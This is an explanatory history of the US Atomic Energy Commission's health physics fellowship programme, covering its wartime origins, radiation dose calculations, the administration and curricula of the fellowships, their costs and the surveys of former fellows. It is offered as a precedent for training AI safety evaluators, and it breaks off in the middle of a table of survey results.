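# The Atomic Energy Commission's Health Physics Fellowships and the Training of AI Safety Evaluators

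## What does a health physicist do, and why were there so few to hire?

Health physicists measure radiation and protect people from it. Their profession began inside the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, then developed in the laboratories and plants of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the atomic programme from 1947 until Congress abolished the agency in the mid-1970s. From the late 1940s to 1973, the commission paid for graduate students to train in health physics. About 910 people held its regular fellowships, which combined university study with practical work at an atomic laboratory. While the programme ran, health physicists also founded a society, a journal and a certifying board.

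An AI safety evaluator tests an AI system, or audits its developer, to judge whether the system is dangerous or its safeguards work. Anyone who proposes to train evaluators with public money can look to the Atomic Energy Commission's fellowships, an earlier government effort to train people to oversee a different hazardous technology. How far the comparison holds depends partly on what health physicists did and why the commission could not simply advertise for them.

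The commission owned most of its sites but hired companies and universities to run them. Union Carbide ran the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, and Du Pont and then General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. A health physicist in the atomic programme therefore usually worked for a contractor.

### Dose, and how much of it to allow

Ionizing radiation carries enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. Karl Morgan, a physicist who directed health physics at Oak Ridge from 1944 to 1972, put the threshold at about 15 electron-volts, compared with one to four for visible light. His figures come from interview extracts that Marlin (2005), in *Health Physicists*, copied to an online forum for nuclear workers. X-rays and gamma rays are ionizing, as are the alpha particles, beta particles and neutrons that radioactive materials and reactors emit. Ionizing radiation can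 damage living tissue enough to redden or burn the skin within days or weeks, and smaller doses can cause cancer years later.

Dose is the amount of radiation a person receives. The older unit, the roentgen, measures the ionization that X-rays or gamma rays produce in air, while the newer rem accounts for biological effect. For gamma rays, one roentgen is nearly equal to one rem, so the difference matters little below.

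The permissible dose was the amount of radiation a worker could receive in a set period under the standard then in force. The people who set it knew it was a judgement. In its *Quarterly Progress Report* (1950), the commission told Congress that some exposure was known to harm people, but that needlessly strict standards would raise costs and make the plants less efficient, so it was looking for an "optimum" level of protection. The evidence was thin, because most early experiments used rats and mice and lasted a year or two. The commission admitted considerable uncertainty in extrapolating from them to low exposures over a human lifetime. When Morgan was asked in old age how his group had worked out what was safe, he said he did not know that they ever had. "We determined what we considered acceptable," he said.

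### One curie of cobalt-60

Suppose that a technician has to repair a pump two metres from an unshielded piece of cobalt-60, a radioactive metal made in reactors. Its activity is one curie, or 37 billion atomic disintegrations a second. The health physicist has to decide how long the technician may stay. For a small source the sum is short:

dose rate = source constant × activity ÷ distance squared

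The source constant differs from one radioactive material to another. For cobalt-60 it is about 1.32 roentgens an hour for one curie at one metre. The rate falls with the square of the distance because the rays spread out over a sphere, whose area grows with the square of its radius. At two metres the rate is 1.32 × 1 ÷ 4, or about 0.33 roentgen an hour. The usual American limit in the early 1950s was 0.3 roentgen a week. The technician would reach that limit in 0.3 ÷ 0.33, or about 0.91 of an hour (roughly 55 minutes), and must then stay away from radiation for the rest of the week.

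Lead helps a great deal. About 1.2 centimetres of it halves the gamma rays from cobalt-60 and about 4 centimetres cuts them to a tenth (rounded textbook values for a broad beam). The same limit then gives these working times:

| Position | Dose rate (roentgens an hour) | Time to reach 0.3 roentgen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres, no shield | 132 | 8 seconds |
| 1 metre, no shield | 1.32 | 14 minutes |
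| 2 metres, no shield | 0.33 | 55 minutes |
| 4 metres, no shield | 0.083 | 3 hours 38 minutes |
| 2 metres, 1.2 cm of lead | 0.165 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 2 metres, 4 cm of lead | 0.033 | 9 hours |
| 2 metres, 6.6 cm of lead | 0.0074 | about 40 hours |

The first row is the reason for long-handled tools. The last row describes a technician who can work a full week beside the source.

The limit changed over time. Carl Gamertsfelder, one of the first health physicists, recalled the wartime guidance as 100 millirem (0.1 rem) a day in *Tenure at Oak Ridge and Move to Hanford*, a section of his U.S. Department of Energy interview. Workers were also advised to take at least a month's holiday each year, all at once, but neither the limit nor the holiday was mandatory. The wartime limit would have allowed 18 minutes a day beside the same pump, which over a six-day week adds up to twice the later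 allowance.

This calculation takes only school algebra, but it takes training to know whether the inputs are right: whether the source is the only one in the room, whether the shield has a gap, whether the pump is itself contaminated. So health physicists took measurements, and kept taking them after the work had started. Workers at wartime Hanford wore a badge containing photographic film, which the health physics staff read weekly. They also carried pencil-shaped dose meters, which the staff read daily. Each worker carried two because the meters often failed. Gamertsfelder's group also ran test films through the system to check that the badges were being read correctly. At Oak Ridge, according to Morgan in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plans Laid for Atmospheric Releases of Radioisotopes*, workmen would not dig a trench or go down a ladder unless one of his surveyors stood there with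 an instrument. Morgan was praising his own division and contrasting it with places he thought careless, so his account is better evidence of how the job was supposed to be done than of how consistently it was done that way.

The pump example also leaves out radioactive material that gets inside people. To limit this exposure, the health physicist sets a permissible concentration in air or water, based on how fast the body absorbs and excretes the substance, how much energy its radiation carries and how sensitive the affected organ is. Several of these values were poorly known in 1950, and the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission conceded that its calculations relied on arbitrary safety factors "which may or may not be fully justified".

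When chemists at Hanford dissolved used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, radioactive iodine went up the stack. The first fuel had cooled for about 35 days. Herbert Parker, who led radiation protection at the site, pressed for longer, and the cooling time rose in stages to 80 or 90 days. Iodine-131 loses half its activity every eight days, so 50 extra days would have cut the release from a given batch by a factor of about 75. This part of health physics consisted largely of arguing with production managers. Parker had insisted on not working for anyone responsible for producing plutonium, and Du Pont put his group in its medical division.

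### Who did this work before 1942

People learned that X-rays could cause injury soon after X-rays were discovered. In April 1899 the British Roentgen Society set up a committee to collect evidence of harm. *The Origins of the Health Physics Society* (Kathren and Tarr, 1974) calls this probably the first organised effort in the field. In 1920 the American Roentgen Ray Society established a standing committee on protection, led by a radiologist, and three of its seven members were physicists. In 1924 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller presented the first permissible limit at one of that society's meetings. *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine Before the Manhattan Project* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) gives his monthly limit as one hundredth of the radiation that would redden the skin.

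There were committees, a limit and some measuring equipment, but almost nobody made a living from protection. Kathren and Tarr found few people who gave it even half their time. Kathren (1978) wrote in a later history, *The Health Physics Society*, that there were "few, if any" full-time practitioners before the war. The radiologists on the committees had patients to treat. Industrial hygienists, who deal with dust, fumes and other workplace hazards, had formed an American association in 1939, but radiation was a small part of their work.

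The closest thing to a health physicist was a hospital physicist like Parker. Before the war he helped develop a way to calculate the dose that radium delivers to a tumour, and in 1938 he took charge of radiological physics at a Seattle hospital's tumour institute, according to the National Academies Press' *Memorial Tributes*. But hospital physicists worried mainly about getting enough radiation into the patient. They also had to protect the staff who worked around an X-ray machine and a small stock of radium, but this would seldom have been a full-time job.

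The equipment reflected these priorities. When Gamertsfelder arrived at the University of Chicago in the autumn of 1942, the instruments were suited to measuring cancer treatments. He said in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Oral History of Health Physicist Carl C. Gamertsfelder, Ph.D* (1995) that one survey meter read in roentgens per minute, while the new work called for thousandths of a roentgen per hour. The first unit is 60,000 times the second. The radiation at the pump, where the technician can stay for less than an hour, would have read about 0.0055 roentgens per minute on that meter.

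### The Chicago group

The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory built the first reactor as part of the bomb project. Its leaders expected radiation sources far stronger than any hospital's, so they put Ernest Wollan, a physicist who had worked on cosmic rays, in charge of a group to deal with the danger. Kathren and Tarr list eight original members: Wollan, Parker, Morgan, Gamertsfelder, J. C. Hart, R. R. Coveyou, O. G. Landsverk and L. A. Pardue.

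Histories of the field usually date the eight to 1942, which slightly oversimplifies. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Oral History of Health Physicist Karl Z. Morgan, Ph.D* (1995) puts Morgan's arrival in 1943, and he remembered five people who stayed, with others passing through. The eight were probably everyone who belonged to the group in its first year or so.

Of the eight, only Parker is known to have come from a job that dealt daily with radiation and human health. Hart was a Du Pont chemist. Coveyou, as Gamertsfelder remembered him, was a mathematician with no training in physics. Gamertsfelder himself had written his doctoral thesis on how atoms are arranged in liquids, and had then spent a year at an industrial laboratory whose projects included tank treads and watch springs.

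*Graduate Programs for the Health Physicist in the United States* (Morgan, 1964) explains the name "health physics" by saying that most of the group's members were physicists and the problem concerned health. The National Park Service's *Health Physics* treats the name as a disguise for secret work. Both can be true, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project* (2017) accepts both. The phrase meant nothing to outsiders. When a Chicago official assigned Morgan to the health physics group, Morgan started for the door, protesting that there had been a mistake and that he had never heard of health physics. The official replied that nobody there had heard of it until a few weeks before.

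These people had no course to take, and Morgan wrote that they learned by first-hand experience and trial and error. They began by reading the literature, which held some reports of cancer among women who had painted watch dials with radium and shaped the brush tips with their lips, and several dozen papers on reddened skin, mostly about dentists and radiologists who had injured their hands. The group had no data on gamma rays and assumed that they would act like X-rays of equal energy. It had nothing on neutrons, which a reactor produces in enormous numbers. One of Gamertsfelder's first tasks was to calculate a neutron dose from basic physics, by working out how often neutrons of various energies would collide with hydrogen, which is abundant in the body.

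Early health physicists learned partly by trial and error. On 2 December 1942, when the first reactor started up in a squash court, Gamertsfelder monitored gamma rays with a chamber that the laboratory's head, Arthur Compton, had used in balloon flights. The instrument had a second small chamber containing a speck of radioactive material, to cancel the natural radioactivity of its brass walls. It seemed to work at first, but during a longer run its readings began to go backwards. The speck turned out to be uranium, which the reactor's neutrons had presumably made more active. A larger and longer-lasting gap in their knowledge concerned radioactive iodine. In the early days at Hanford, the staff thought people took it in by breathing. They did not yet know that it settles on grass, passes through cows into milk and collects in the small thyroid glands of infants.

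### A school for Hanford

By 1943 the project was building full-scale reactors at Hanford, and eight people were too few to staff them. Part of the Chicago group moved to Oak Ridge, where a pilot reactor was about to start, and Morgan set up a school there. Kathren dates formal training at the Oak Ridge laboratory from 1944.

Du Pont first sent five people to Oak Ridge, but Gamertsfelder found them "totally unacceptable" because he thought they all expected to be plant managers within a few months. The instructors sent them back and complained. Du Pont then sent twelve more, who all did well. The training was quick and close to the work, with a running reactor on the same site. It all happened within the ten or eleven months that Gamertsfelder spent at Oak Ridge before he left for Hanford in the late summer of 1944.

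The careers of two of the twelve are easy to trace. John Healy earned a degree in chemical engineering in 1942. He worked in radiation protection at Hanford until 1960 and later on radiation hazards at Los Alamos until 1985, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. C. M. Patterson had a degree in pharmacy. According to a U.S. Department of Energy note accompanying Gamertsfelder's interview, he supervised radiation protection at Hanford, then ran health physics at the commission's Savannah River plant for 27 years, and his colleagues elected him president of the Health Physics Society for 1962–63.

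At Hanford the twelve joined Parker and Gamertsfelder, and Du Pont added five more people who specialised in the plutonium processing areas, bringing the total to 19. They immediately began training others, mostly men and women with a high school education and some years of work experience, to carry the instruments around the site. Within about two years the project had three grades of staff: a few scientists who invented the methods, graduates in related subjects whom those scientists had taught, and technicians who learned on the job.

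### Three hundred and seventy-five

Demand for health physicists grew after the war. In December 1946 Morgan proposed a summer seminar in health physics at Clinton Laboratories, as the Oak Ridge laboratory was then known. Lum (1946), the laboratory's executive director, wrote to the army's district engineer that he and the physicist Eugene Wigner endorsed the proposal, though they thought a similar plan for biology impractical because the laboratory already had so much to do. He added that every other site with a reactor would need the same kind of safety measures.

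The best figure for the size of the field is the commission's count of approximately 375 professional health physicists. The count appears in a report dated 30 January 1950 that covers October to December 1949, so it describes the end of 1949. It includes people at hospitals and research stations as well as at the commission's own plants and laboratories. The commission did not define "professional", so the total may or may not include the technicians who carried instruments around Hanford. Still, the field grew quickly by any definition, from eight people to some 375 in seven years.

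Formal training was producing very few health physicists. Thirteen students finished the commission's courses in September 1949, of whom eight took health physics jobs and five went back to university. The next class, which started that October, had 21 students on the regular course and three more taking advanced work in radiation biophysics. If one in twenty of the 375 health physicists left the field each year (an assumption, since nobody seems to have recorded the rate), about 19 would have needed replacing. Even if all 21 regular students had taken jobs in the field, it would have grown by only about two people.

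The commission described the shortage of health physicists without giving a number of vacancies. In the 1950 report it predicted that the need for competent health physicists would rise along with atomic production and the use of radioactive isotopes. In about 1953 it wrote that the pressing problems of health physics went beyond the supply of "presently trained and available personnel". In both passages the commission was explaining why it meant to keep paying for training, so it had a reason to stress the need. A growing need is believable given how many reactors and isotope users were on the way, but any precise figure for the shortage would be a guess.

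The commission had to create its experts because there was no profession to recruit from. In 1942 no group of people did the work full time, and there was no degree or society through which to find them. But the wartime record shows that this mattered little to anyone willing to teach. A pharmacist and a chemical engineer became senior practitioners after less than a year of instruction, and the five people the instructors rejected fell short in attitude. Most of the 375 must also have come from other occupations and learned largely on the job, since courses turned out only a dozen or so graduates at a time.

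Hygienists probably could not have filled the gap, because the commission was short of them too. By 1953 it was paying to train them, with four trainees in the first year and eight chosen for the second. Some hygienists did move into health physics, and their association later argued that radiation protection was only a branch of its own field.

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission lacked places where people could learn health physics. The reactors stood on closed sites, and much of the knowledge about working safely beside them was secret or known only to a few dozen people who already had full-time jobs there. A physicist at an ordinary university in 1946 could not have learned the trade. On-the-job training avoided this problem, but it tied each recruit to one plant's habits. The commission said it ran courses because it wanted something "more comprehensive."

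Many people wanted to train as health physicists. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission reported about 190 applicants for 40 fellowships in the class starting in the autumn of 1950. The selection committee was turning away nearly four out of five applicants, though some were no doubt unsuitable.

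## How were the fellowships run, and what did fellows study?

The Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies awarded its first health physics fellowships, 40 in all, for the class of 1950. The Institute was a consortium of universities, separate from the Oak Ridge laboratory where many fellows would do their practical work. Since 1948 the commission had supported its trainees through the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, but the Council gave up the job over a loyalty test.

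### The loyalty rider

In 1948 the commission began paying for graduate and postdoctoral study in all the sciences, because no other federal agency had a broad enough mandate at the time. Most awards went to general fellows, such as chemists or zoologists, who studied at universities across the country. Health physics trainees became a special group within the same program. Bair (2005), in an obituary of the Rochester biologist Newell Stannard, gives the official title of their fellowships as "Technical Fellowships in Radiological Physics". Radiological physics covered hospital work as well as radiation protection, and the commission kept the name into the 1950s.

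In August 1949 Congress passed the appropriation act that funded the commission for 1950. A rider barred the commission from using that money to pay any fellow who had not been found loyal. The rule applied to botanists with no access to secrets as well as to reactor physicists. After a long debate, the National Research Council decided to make no new appointments under the rule, but it continued to look after its existing fellows.

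The commission gave the health physics fellowships directly to the Oak Ridge Institute, beginning with the class of 1950–51. Four regional boards ran the general fellowships for one year, under the University of Chicago, the University of California, the Oak Ridge Institute and Associated Universities, the consortium that operated Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. The commission disliked the lack of uniformity, and on 1 July 1951 it gave the whole programme to the Institute.

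| Academic year | Who ran the general fellowships | Applicants | New awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–49 | National Research Council | 1,181 | 250 |
| 1949–50 | National Research Council | 702 | 255 |
| 1950–51 | Four regional boards | 436 | 149 |
| 1951–52 | Oak Ridge Institute | 660 | 266 |

The first and larger drop in applications came too early to be explained by the rider, because most people applying for 1949–50 would have done so before Congress acted. The second drop coincided with both the loyalty test and the change of administrators. Applications then recovered by half in 1951–52 with the test still in force, which suggests that the upheaval put off more people than the test did.

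The rider probably mattered even less for health physics, because fellows had to spend three months inside a commission laboratory and would have needed a security clearance for that anyway. The programme had lost its administrator, but it still had nearly five applicants for each place in 1950.

Russell Poor, who directed the commission's Division of Nuclear Education and Training, gave a different history of the general fellowships in *The Atomic Energy Commission and Nuclear Education* (1963). He wrote that three universities (Columbia, Chicago and California) ran them first, then the National Academy of Sciences, then the Oak Ridge Institute. The order in the table has better support. Bair, who arrived at Rochester as a student in September 1949, wrote that the Academy was administering the health physics fellowships by October 1948. According to an Atomic Energy Commission report from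 about the turn of 1950, the National Research Council had run the health physics courses "until recently". Both documents concern health physics, so they are only indirect evidence about the general fellowships. But the rider also explains why the Council would hand over the fellowships in 1950, and nothing comparable explains why three universities would have handed them to the Council before that.

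Poor's three universities seem to come from a misplaced memory of the regional boards of 1950–51. Chicago and California each ran a board, and Columbia belonged to the consortium that ran a third. Poor was speaking thirteen years later and mentioned the matter in only a sentence or two.

He also said that the general fellowships ended in June 1952, but the Institute kept administering them until 1954. These dates are easier to reconcile, since the last new awards were for 1951–52 and the Institute still had existing fellows to look after. Physics Today's *AEC Fellows for 1951–52* counted 343 people holding general fellowships that year, at 70 American universities and research institutions and seven abroad. The National Science Foundation's *Annual Report* (1952) described the first awards of a rival general scheme, which required no loyalty determination. The commission saw no reason to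 duplicate it, and from then on paid only for fellowships in special fields that it needed, including health physics.

### Who got in

Physics Today's *AEC Fellowships for 1952–53* (1952), a notice printed that January, set out the terms for applicants. Students could get a form from the head of a science or engineering department, or by writing to the Institute in Oak Ridge, and had to return it by 1 March. They needed a bachelor's degree by the time the fellowship started. The Institute preferred a major in physics, chemistry or engineering, and a minor in mathematics, biophysics or a similar subject.

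These preferences were narrower than wartime practice. C. M. Patterson, the pharmacist Du Pont had sent to Morgan's school, would not have had the preferred degree. By 1964 he was on the board that oversaw the fellowships.

Most of the people who chose the fellows knew the work firsthand. In April 1950 an ad hoc committee of six picked 40 fellows, 20 for each university, and a list of alternates. The Atomic Energy Commission listed the committee's members in a progress report: Walter Claus, a biophysicist on the commission's staff; Elda Anderson, who ran health physics training at Oak Ridge; Poor, who was then at the Oak Ridge Institute; Newton Underwood of Vanderbilt University; and Henry Blair and Stannard of the University of Rochester. Three of the six worked at the universities that would teach the fellows, so to some extent the teachers chose their own students.

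A standing Health Physics Fellowship Board took over from the committee. Stannard, who served on it twice, recalled in *The Birth of the HPS* (Walchuk, 2005) that each of the commission's fellowship programmes had a "hands-on" board that examined every application. Thirty-six people sat on the health physics board between 1950 and 1970. Sixteen came from universities, 13 from the commission's laboratories and plants or the contractors that ran them, three from private companies, two from other public agencies and two from the commission's own staff. The Institute's directors appointed them. For the general fellowships, panels at the National Research Council had instead screened the candidates, and the Institute's board had appointed fellows on their advice.

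By 1963 the commission was considering a traineeship scheme, described by Poor, in which it would pay a university a lump sum and let the university select its own students, as the National Institutes of Health already did with training grants. The health physics fellowships nevertheless kept their national board until at least 1970, and the Institute ran them until they ended.

In 1952–53 an unmarried fellow received $1,500 a year, very roughly $18,000 in today's prices. The Institute added $500 for a wife and $250 for each of up to two dependent children, so the largest stipend was $2,500. It also paid the university's tuition and fees.

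This was enough to fill the places but probably kept some people from applying. According to Poor, modest stipends and low family allowances usually failed to hold married graduates, whom industry could pay far more, unless their wives found jobs, which was hard in many university towns. Even so, he reported that the commission had more qualified applicants than fellowships. The board could therefore fill its fellowships despite losing candidates to industry, though a disproportionate share of those it lost would have been people with families.

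Fellows had to be American citizens and obtain a security clearance. At Rochester, they shared classrooms with students from the armed forces and, as Bair recalls, many from abroad. Most of the early students there were veterans of the Second World War.

Other exclusions have to be partly inferred. The allowance for "a wife" suggests that the Institute expected men to apply, although women did hold fellowships and two women, Anderson and the physicist Isabel Tipton, sat on the board. Vanderbilt did not admit a Black student until 1953, when it admitted one to its divinity school, so half the places in the first classes were closed to Black applicants regardless of the board's opinion of them. The programme's statistics group former fellows by employer but not by sex or race, and it is unclear how many candidates failed to get a clearance.

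### Nine months of courses

Rochester had to start teaching before it was ready. During the war the university had studied the toxicity of uranium and other radioactive materials for the bomb project, and in 1947 it hired Stannard to turn that research project into a graduate school. He was a physiologist who had spent the war studying carbon monoxide and other toxic gases for the navy. He said he "didn't know beans about atomic energy", and a pathologist named George Casarett spent afternoons and some evenings teaching him the work.

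The first students began to arrive in November 1948 and found no classrooms or teaching laboratories. A year later the Atomic Energy Commission reported that a training building on the campus was substantially complete, at a cost of $1,089,000. That sum would have paid the basic $1,500 stipends of a class of 20 for 36 years. The comparison is a little unfair because fellows shared the building with other students, but it shows that stipends were only part of what the commission had to pay for.

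Stannard and his colleagues put together a full curriculum during that first year. Bair lists nine subjects, which appear below with a note on the purpose of each.

| Subject taught at Rochester | Why a health physicist needs it |
|---|---|
| Biological effects of radiation | To judge what a given dose does to a person |
| Physics | To calculate dose rates and shielding |
| Instrumentation | To choose a meter and know when to distrust it |
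| Monitoring | To survey rooms, air and surfaces |
| Personnel dosimetry | To work out each worker's dose from films and pocket meters |
| Counting | To measure weak radioactivity in samples |
| Toxicology | To predict where a swallowed or inhaled substance goes |
| Pathology | To recognise the damage in tissue |
| Genetics | To consider harm to later generations |

Stannard taught the first of these himself. According to Walchuk, William Bale, a biophysicist also on the Rochester staff, had already drafted an early syllabus for teaching radiation protection. Bale thought the radioactive materials in the project's laboratories were a negligible hazard compared with some of the other things nearby.

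Counting sounds like the easiest item on the list. Suppose the health physicist in the earlier example wipes the pump with a piece of filter paper to find out whether it is contaminated. The paper gives 40 counts in one minute under a detector, and a clean paper gives 30. Atoms decay at random, so a count of *N* has a typical error of about the square root of *N*, and the error on the difference between two counts is the square root of their sum:

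difference = 40 − 30 = 10 counts

error = √(40 + 30) ≈ 8 counts

The excess is barely larger than its error, and the pump might be clean. If the health physicist instead counts each paper for 25 minutes and gets 1,000 counts and 750, the excess is still 10 counts a minute, but its error falls to √1,750 ÷ 25, or about 1.7. The pump is then almost certainly contaminated. A technician who had learned only to read the dial would have had no reason to take the longer count.

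Toxicology matters because the body gets rid of radioactive material at its own pace while the material decays. If *P* is the time in which half the atoms decay and *B* is the time in which the body excretes half the substance, the two combine like this:

1 ÷ effective half-life = 1 ÷ *P* + 1 ÷ *B*

For iodine-131, *P* is eight days and *B*, for iodine in the thyroid, is about 100 days. The effective half-life is about 7.4 days, and it would hardly change even if the thyroid figure were badly wrong. For plutonium-239, *P* is about 24,000 years, so the effective half-life depends almost entirely on *B*, which is on the order of 50 years in bone. A physicist therefore needs almost no physiology to get the right answer for iodine, but the plutonium calculation is mostly a matter of physiology.

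Vanderbilt, in Nashville, emphasised physics and health physics with some biology, while Rochester emphasised biology with some physics. Rochester fellows also studied alongside people doing the relevant research. Bale's division worked on radium, radon, plutonium and polonium, Harold Hodge's pharmacology division worked on uranium, and a medical division did the more clinical work.

Rochester's largest post-war experiment gives some idea of the research going on around the fellows. Staff exposed animals to uranium dioxide dust five days a week for up to five years, then watched them for up to six more. Stannard said the animals' lungs were black with the dust. A few animals eventually developed lung cancer, and he concluded, without defining "major," that natural uranium was not a major lung cancer hazard.

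At both universities, the first year could count towards an ordinary master's degree. For students who wanted more, Rochester at first offered only a master's in radiation biology. Stannard pressed for a doctorate, and Bair, his first graduate student, received what Stannard described as the world's first PhD in the subject.

Sources disagree about when Vanderbilt joined. Bair pairs it with the Oak Ridge laboratory from 1948, but the commission's report on the class that started in October 1949 places the regular students only at Oak Ridge and Rochester. The Oak Ridge laboratory closed its school in 1950. Most likely its trainees took their classes at the laboratory until then, and Vanderbilt took over the classroom teaching that autumn. Bair was at Rochester at the time, so his account of Rochester deserves more trust than his account of Vanderbilt.

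Before the laboratory's school closed, the Atomic Energy Commission published lectures from it as *Lectures notes, health physics training lectures, 1948-49* (1950), an unclassified volume of just over 100 pages. Professors outside the restricted sites could now read at least some of what health physicists knew, which mattered later, when the commission wanted more universities to teach the subject.

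### Three months at a laboratory

When classes ended, fellows spent the summer at a commission laboratory. Vanderbilt's fellows went to Oak Ridge and Rochester's went to Brookhaven. This field training took up a quarter of the fellowship, and the commission intended it to give fellows practical experience of health physics operations.

A fellow at Oak Ridge joined a division that Morgan had organised into applied work, education and research. The site had many real problems for health physicists to consider. In the spring of 1950, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff were drafting a paper on what would happen if a flash flood broke White Oak Dam, which held back water contaminated by the laboratory's waste. They considered the physical and psychological dangers, and proposed rebuilding or strengthening the dam.

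The laboratories also taught people who were not fellows. That same spring, 19 trainees from Maine to Puerto Rico completed a course at Brookhaven in radiological monitoring for civil defence, so that they could train others at home. The course was much shorter and narrower than the fellowship.

As the number of universities grew, Oak Ridge and Brookhaven could no longer take all the fellows. The commission arranged for two more laboratories to take fellows each summer, in rotation from a list of seven. Each laboratory agreed to do this every third year. The commission may have rotated them to spare their staff. Poor described education as a by-product of the laboratories' research and development, and supervising beginners takes staff away from that work.

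By 1971–72 the nine laboratories were Oak Ridge, Brookhaven, Argonne near Chicago, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's two sites at Berkeley and Livermore, the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho, the Pacific Northwest Laboratory at Hanford, Savannah River and the Puerto Rico Nuclear Center. Each named an adviser for the fellows. Morgan was still the adviser at Oak Ridge, Patterson was the adviser at Savannah River, and Ronald Kathren was the adviser at Hanford. Kathren later wrote some of the field's main histories, so he had helped to run the programme before he wrote them.

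### From two universities to eighteen

For 1953–54, the Atomic Energy Commission (1953) planned to expand the program to about 75 fellows, with no more than 25 at any one place. Rochester and Vanderbilt would continue, and the University of Washington in Seattle would join them, with field training at Hanford. Reaching 75 would require all three universities to be full.

The class planned for 1953 was nearly twice the size of the 1950 class, and the programme cannot have kept admitting that many. Its roughly 910 regular fellows average about 40 a year over the classes from 1950 to 1972, or about 36 if the two earlier classes are included. Either the 1953 class was smaller than planned or later classes shrank to make up for it.

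The number of universities did grow. Eighteen were taking part in 1971–72:

- in the South, Vanderbilt, Tennessee, Kentucky, Georgia Tech and Texas A&M
- in the Northeast, Rochester, Harvard, New York University, Rutgers and Pittsburgh
- in the Midwest, Purdue, Illinois, Kansas, Michigan and Minnesota
- elsewhere, Washington, the University of California at Berkeley and the University of Puerto Rico

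Bair counts 17, which may be the total for a slightly different year.

These two trends probably left each fellow with fewer classmates on the same award. In 1950 a fellow had 19. If the last classes were near the average size, 18 universities shared about 40 new fellows, or roughly two each. A fellow at Kansas or Kentucky in 1971 might have been the only new one in the department.

The fellowship board responded by specifying the first year more tightly. It had initially let Rochester and Vanderbilt teach to their strengths, but it later set courses that every participating university had to include. A university that wanted fellows then had to submit a proposal meeting the commission's requirements. Because there were so few fellows in each place, the prescribed courses and the summer at a laboratory were most of what the fellows had in common.

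The Institute also ran a larger, similar programme in nuclear science and engineering. In that programme, a faculty adviser at each university had to make sure that fellows enrolled in the required courses, report on their progress, recommend renewals and check that their theses were in the right area. Health physics fellows also had an adviser at each university, who probably had much the same duties.

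Texas A&M planned a health physics programme around courses and equipment it already had. Physics Today's *Departmental programs* (1965) describes the planned master's and doctoral degrees in nuclear engineering with an emphasis on health physics. Students would take many of the same courses as the nuclear engineers. The university owned a five-megawatt reactor, a strong gamma-ray source and several assemblies of nuclear fuel too small to sustain a chain reaction. The research topics were dosimetry, radiation effects, radiation biophysics, environmental evaluation, reactor shielding and hazards analysis. The programme was closer to Vanderbilt's version of the subject than to Rochester's, and its work on shielding and hazards analysis reflected the growing number of reactors.

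The commission had reasons to fund more than health physics training. In December 1962 the President's Science Advisory Committee had called for far more graduate students in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences, and for strong departments in more parts of the country. Poor said the commission would direct part of its educational work towards those goals. He also said it kept its own schools under review to make sure they taught only what universities did not. On that principle, the commission's laboratories had less reason to teach health physics as more universities learned to teach it.

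Adding universities did not necessarily improve a programme. The Institute also ran a small industrial hygiene fellowship programme, whose board resisted adding universities even though several wanted to join. At times the board could not find enough qualified applicants for its eight or so places each year. The health physics board had many more applicants to choose from, at least in 1950.

In the autumn of 1949, the three advanced students went to other universities, two to Minnesota and one to the California Institute of Technology. The commission later offered regular fellows a second year and then a third, so that they could work towards a PhD at universities able to supervise research in the field.

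Most fellows did not stay that long. The 910 fellows used 1,381 fellowship years, an average of about one and a half each. If everyone completed the first year and nobody had more than three, somewhere between a quarter and a half of them received at least one extra year. The low figure assumes that everyone who continued stayed for three years, and the high one that they all stopped after two.

The commission's Division of Biology and Medicine oversaw the fellowships at first, with advice from a committee of academics, officials and industry representatives that Stannard chaired for four years. By the early 1960s several divisions had built up separate educational programmes, an arrangement that Poor admitted had "always been confusing" to universities. In July 1962 the commission combined the life sciences and physical sciences programmes in Poor's office, which was responsible for about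 25 special programmes. The Institute continued to deal with the fellows.

### Fellowships for people already in post

In 1960 the commission added advanced health physics fellowships for people with at least two years of experience in the field. By then, some people who had learned on the job would have been supervising younger colleagues who, unlike them, had taken a year of graduate courses.

Only 30 people held these fellowships, but they held them for longer than regular fellows did. They used 77 fellowship years, or about 2.6 each, which suggests that many were working towards doctorates. Each year cost the commission about $7,750, compared with about $4,400 for a regular fellow, presumably because people with established careers and household expenses needed more money than new graduates did. The gap may also be partly due to the regular figure including the cheaper years of the early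 1950s.

The commission ended the advanced fellowships in 1967, saying that most of the people they were meant for had by then got what they needed. Thirty is few compared with the roughly 375 professional health physicists of 1949. Some of those had surely retired or changed occupation, and others may have felt they had learned enough from 15 years of working at reactors. Leaving a job for two or three years is also difficult. Employees of the commission and its contractors at Oak Ridge had an easier option, since they could study under the University of Tennessee through the Institute's resident graduate programme there.

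## Did the fellows become working health physicists?

Most did. In 1971 the programme's administrators surveyed 882 former fellows, and 677 of the 823 who replied were working in health physics or studying it further. It is much harder to say how many would have entered the field without a fellowship, because nobody seems to have tracked the applicants the board rejected.

The Oak Ridge Institute later renamed itself Oak Ridge Associated Universities, or ORAU. According to ORAU's history of its early years, the regular health physics fellowships cost $6,078,000, very roughly $65 million in today's prices. The table compares them with the commission's other fellowships:

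| Programme | Fellows | Fellowship years | Cost | Cost per fellowship year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General fellowships | 920 | 1,061 | $4,382,000 | $4,130 |
| Health physics | 910 | 1,381 | $6,078,000 | $4,400 |
| Advanced health physics | 30 | 77 | $597,000 | $7,750 |
| Industrial hygiene | 80 | 89 | $466,000 | $5,240 |
| Nuclear science and engineering | 1,380 | 2,457 | $12,960,000 | $5,270 |

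These totals probably cover stipends, allowances, tuition and perhaps the Institute's office costs. They almost certainly leave out the training building at Rochester and the time laboratory staff spent supervising fellows each summer. Adding the building alone would raise the cost of a health physics fellowship year to about $5,200.

### The 1971 survey

The Institute surveyed its former health physics fellows in 1954, 1956, 1962, 1964 and 1966, then every year through 1971. ORAU reports that these surveys consistently found 70 to 80% of them working in health physics or continuing their education. The 1971 result was 82%, slightly above the usual range.

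| Where respondents were in 1971 | Replies | In health physics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 260 | 242 | 93% |
| University teaching | 162 | 145 | 90% |
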